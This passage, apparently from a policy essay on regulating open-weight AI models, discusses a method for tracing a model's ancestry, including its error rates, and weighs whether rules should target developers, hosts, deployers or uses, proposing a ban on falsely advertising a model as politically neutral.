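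When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method found both 96 percent of the time and returned 2.1 models on average. Older methods test each candidate separately, so the chance of a false match grows with the number of candidates. If each comparison had a 1 percent chance of a false match, a model unrelated to any of 50 candidates would have about a 40 percent chance of matching at least one.

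In another test, the method had to tell 100 derivatives from 100 unrelated models. It found more than 97 percent of the derivatives, and more than 97 percent of the models it flagged were derivatives. This implies that it wrongly flagged at most about 3 percent of the unrelated models, but even a 3 percent rate would make many of the flags wrong if derivatives were rare. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 models, of which 500 are undeclared derivatives of a banned one. If the method caught 97 percent of the derivatives and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the other models, it would catch 485 derivatives but also flag 285 unrelated models, so 37 percent of its flags would be wrong.

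Tracing a model's origin would probably be harder in real cases. The main experiments used models with at most 3 billion weights whose uploaders had openly named the parent models, so they don't show how well the method works when someone tries to hide a model's origin. The method is also designed to detect models derived from another model's weights, not models trained on its answers. A regulator could use it to decide which models to investigate, then ask the companies for their training records.

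### Developers, hosts, deployers and uses

The case for regulating developers is strongest for dangerous capabilities. Few companies can train a frontier model, and only they can leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining or test the worst case before publishing the weights. But a country's rules do little if people can download an equally capable model from a developer outside its reach. Regulation therefore requires cooperation among the few countries whose companies build the best models. Such cooperation isn't worthwhile for political neutrality, because the campaign group needs only a mediocre model.

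A few hosts account for a large share of downloads, so a rule for hosts could affect many users at once. But a host can't tell from a model's weights what people will do with it. A security team testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may want the same modified model. A host facing penalties would probably remove the model for both, along with controversial but lawful models. A duty to label tested models and act on specific reports would carry less risk than a general duty to keep dangerous models off the site.

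Deployers, the companies and institutions that put a model into use, are the best target for rules about ordinary behavior. Testing the deployed model can reveal a slant whether it came from the original developer, a fine-tune or the system prompt. EU law already shifts some duties to deployers. For example, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company counts as the model's provider.

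Small deployers could struggle to meet requirements to test the models they use. A small hospital, for example, may not have the staff to write a test of a model's political behavior or much reason to care about the result. A long list of required tests might lead it to buy a closed model from a large company instead. Governments could reduce the burden by publishing standard tests and requiring only those relevant to the deployer's work.

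Rules on how people use models, such as laws against fraud and hacking, apply no matter how someone obtained or modified them. They also leave a party's speechwriter free to use a partisan model. But authorities usually enforce these rules after the harm is done, which is tolerable for a misleading campaign advertisement but not for an epidemic.

The most practical rule on political neutrality would be a ban on deception. The campaign group could retrain a model to argue for its party and offer it to voters under the party's name, but advertising the model as neutral would be illegal. A regulator could check a claim of neutrality by running a few thousand paired questions on the public version, without needing to know who trained the model or what it was built from.
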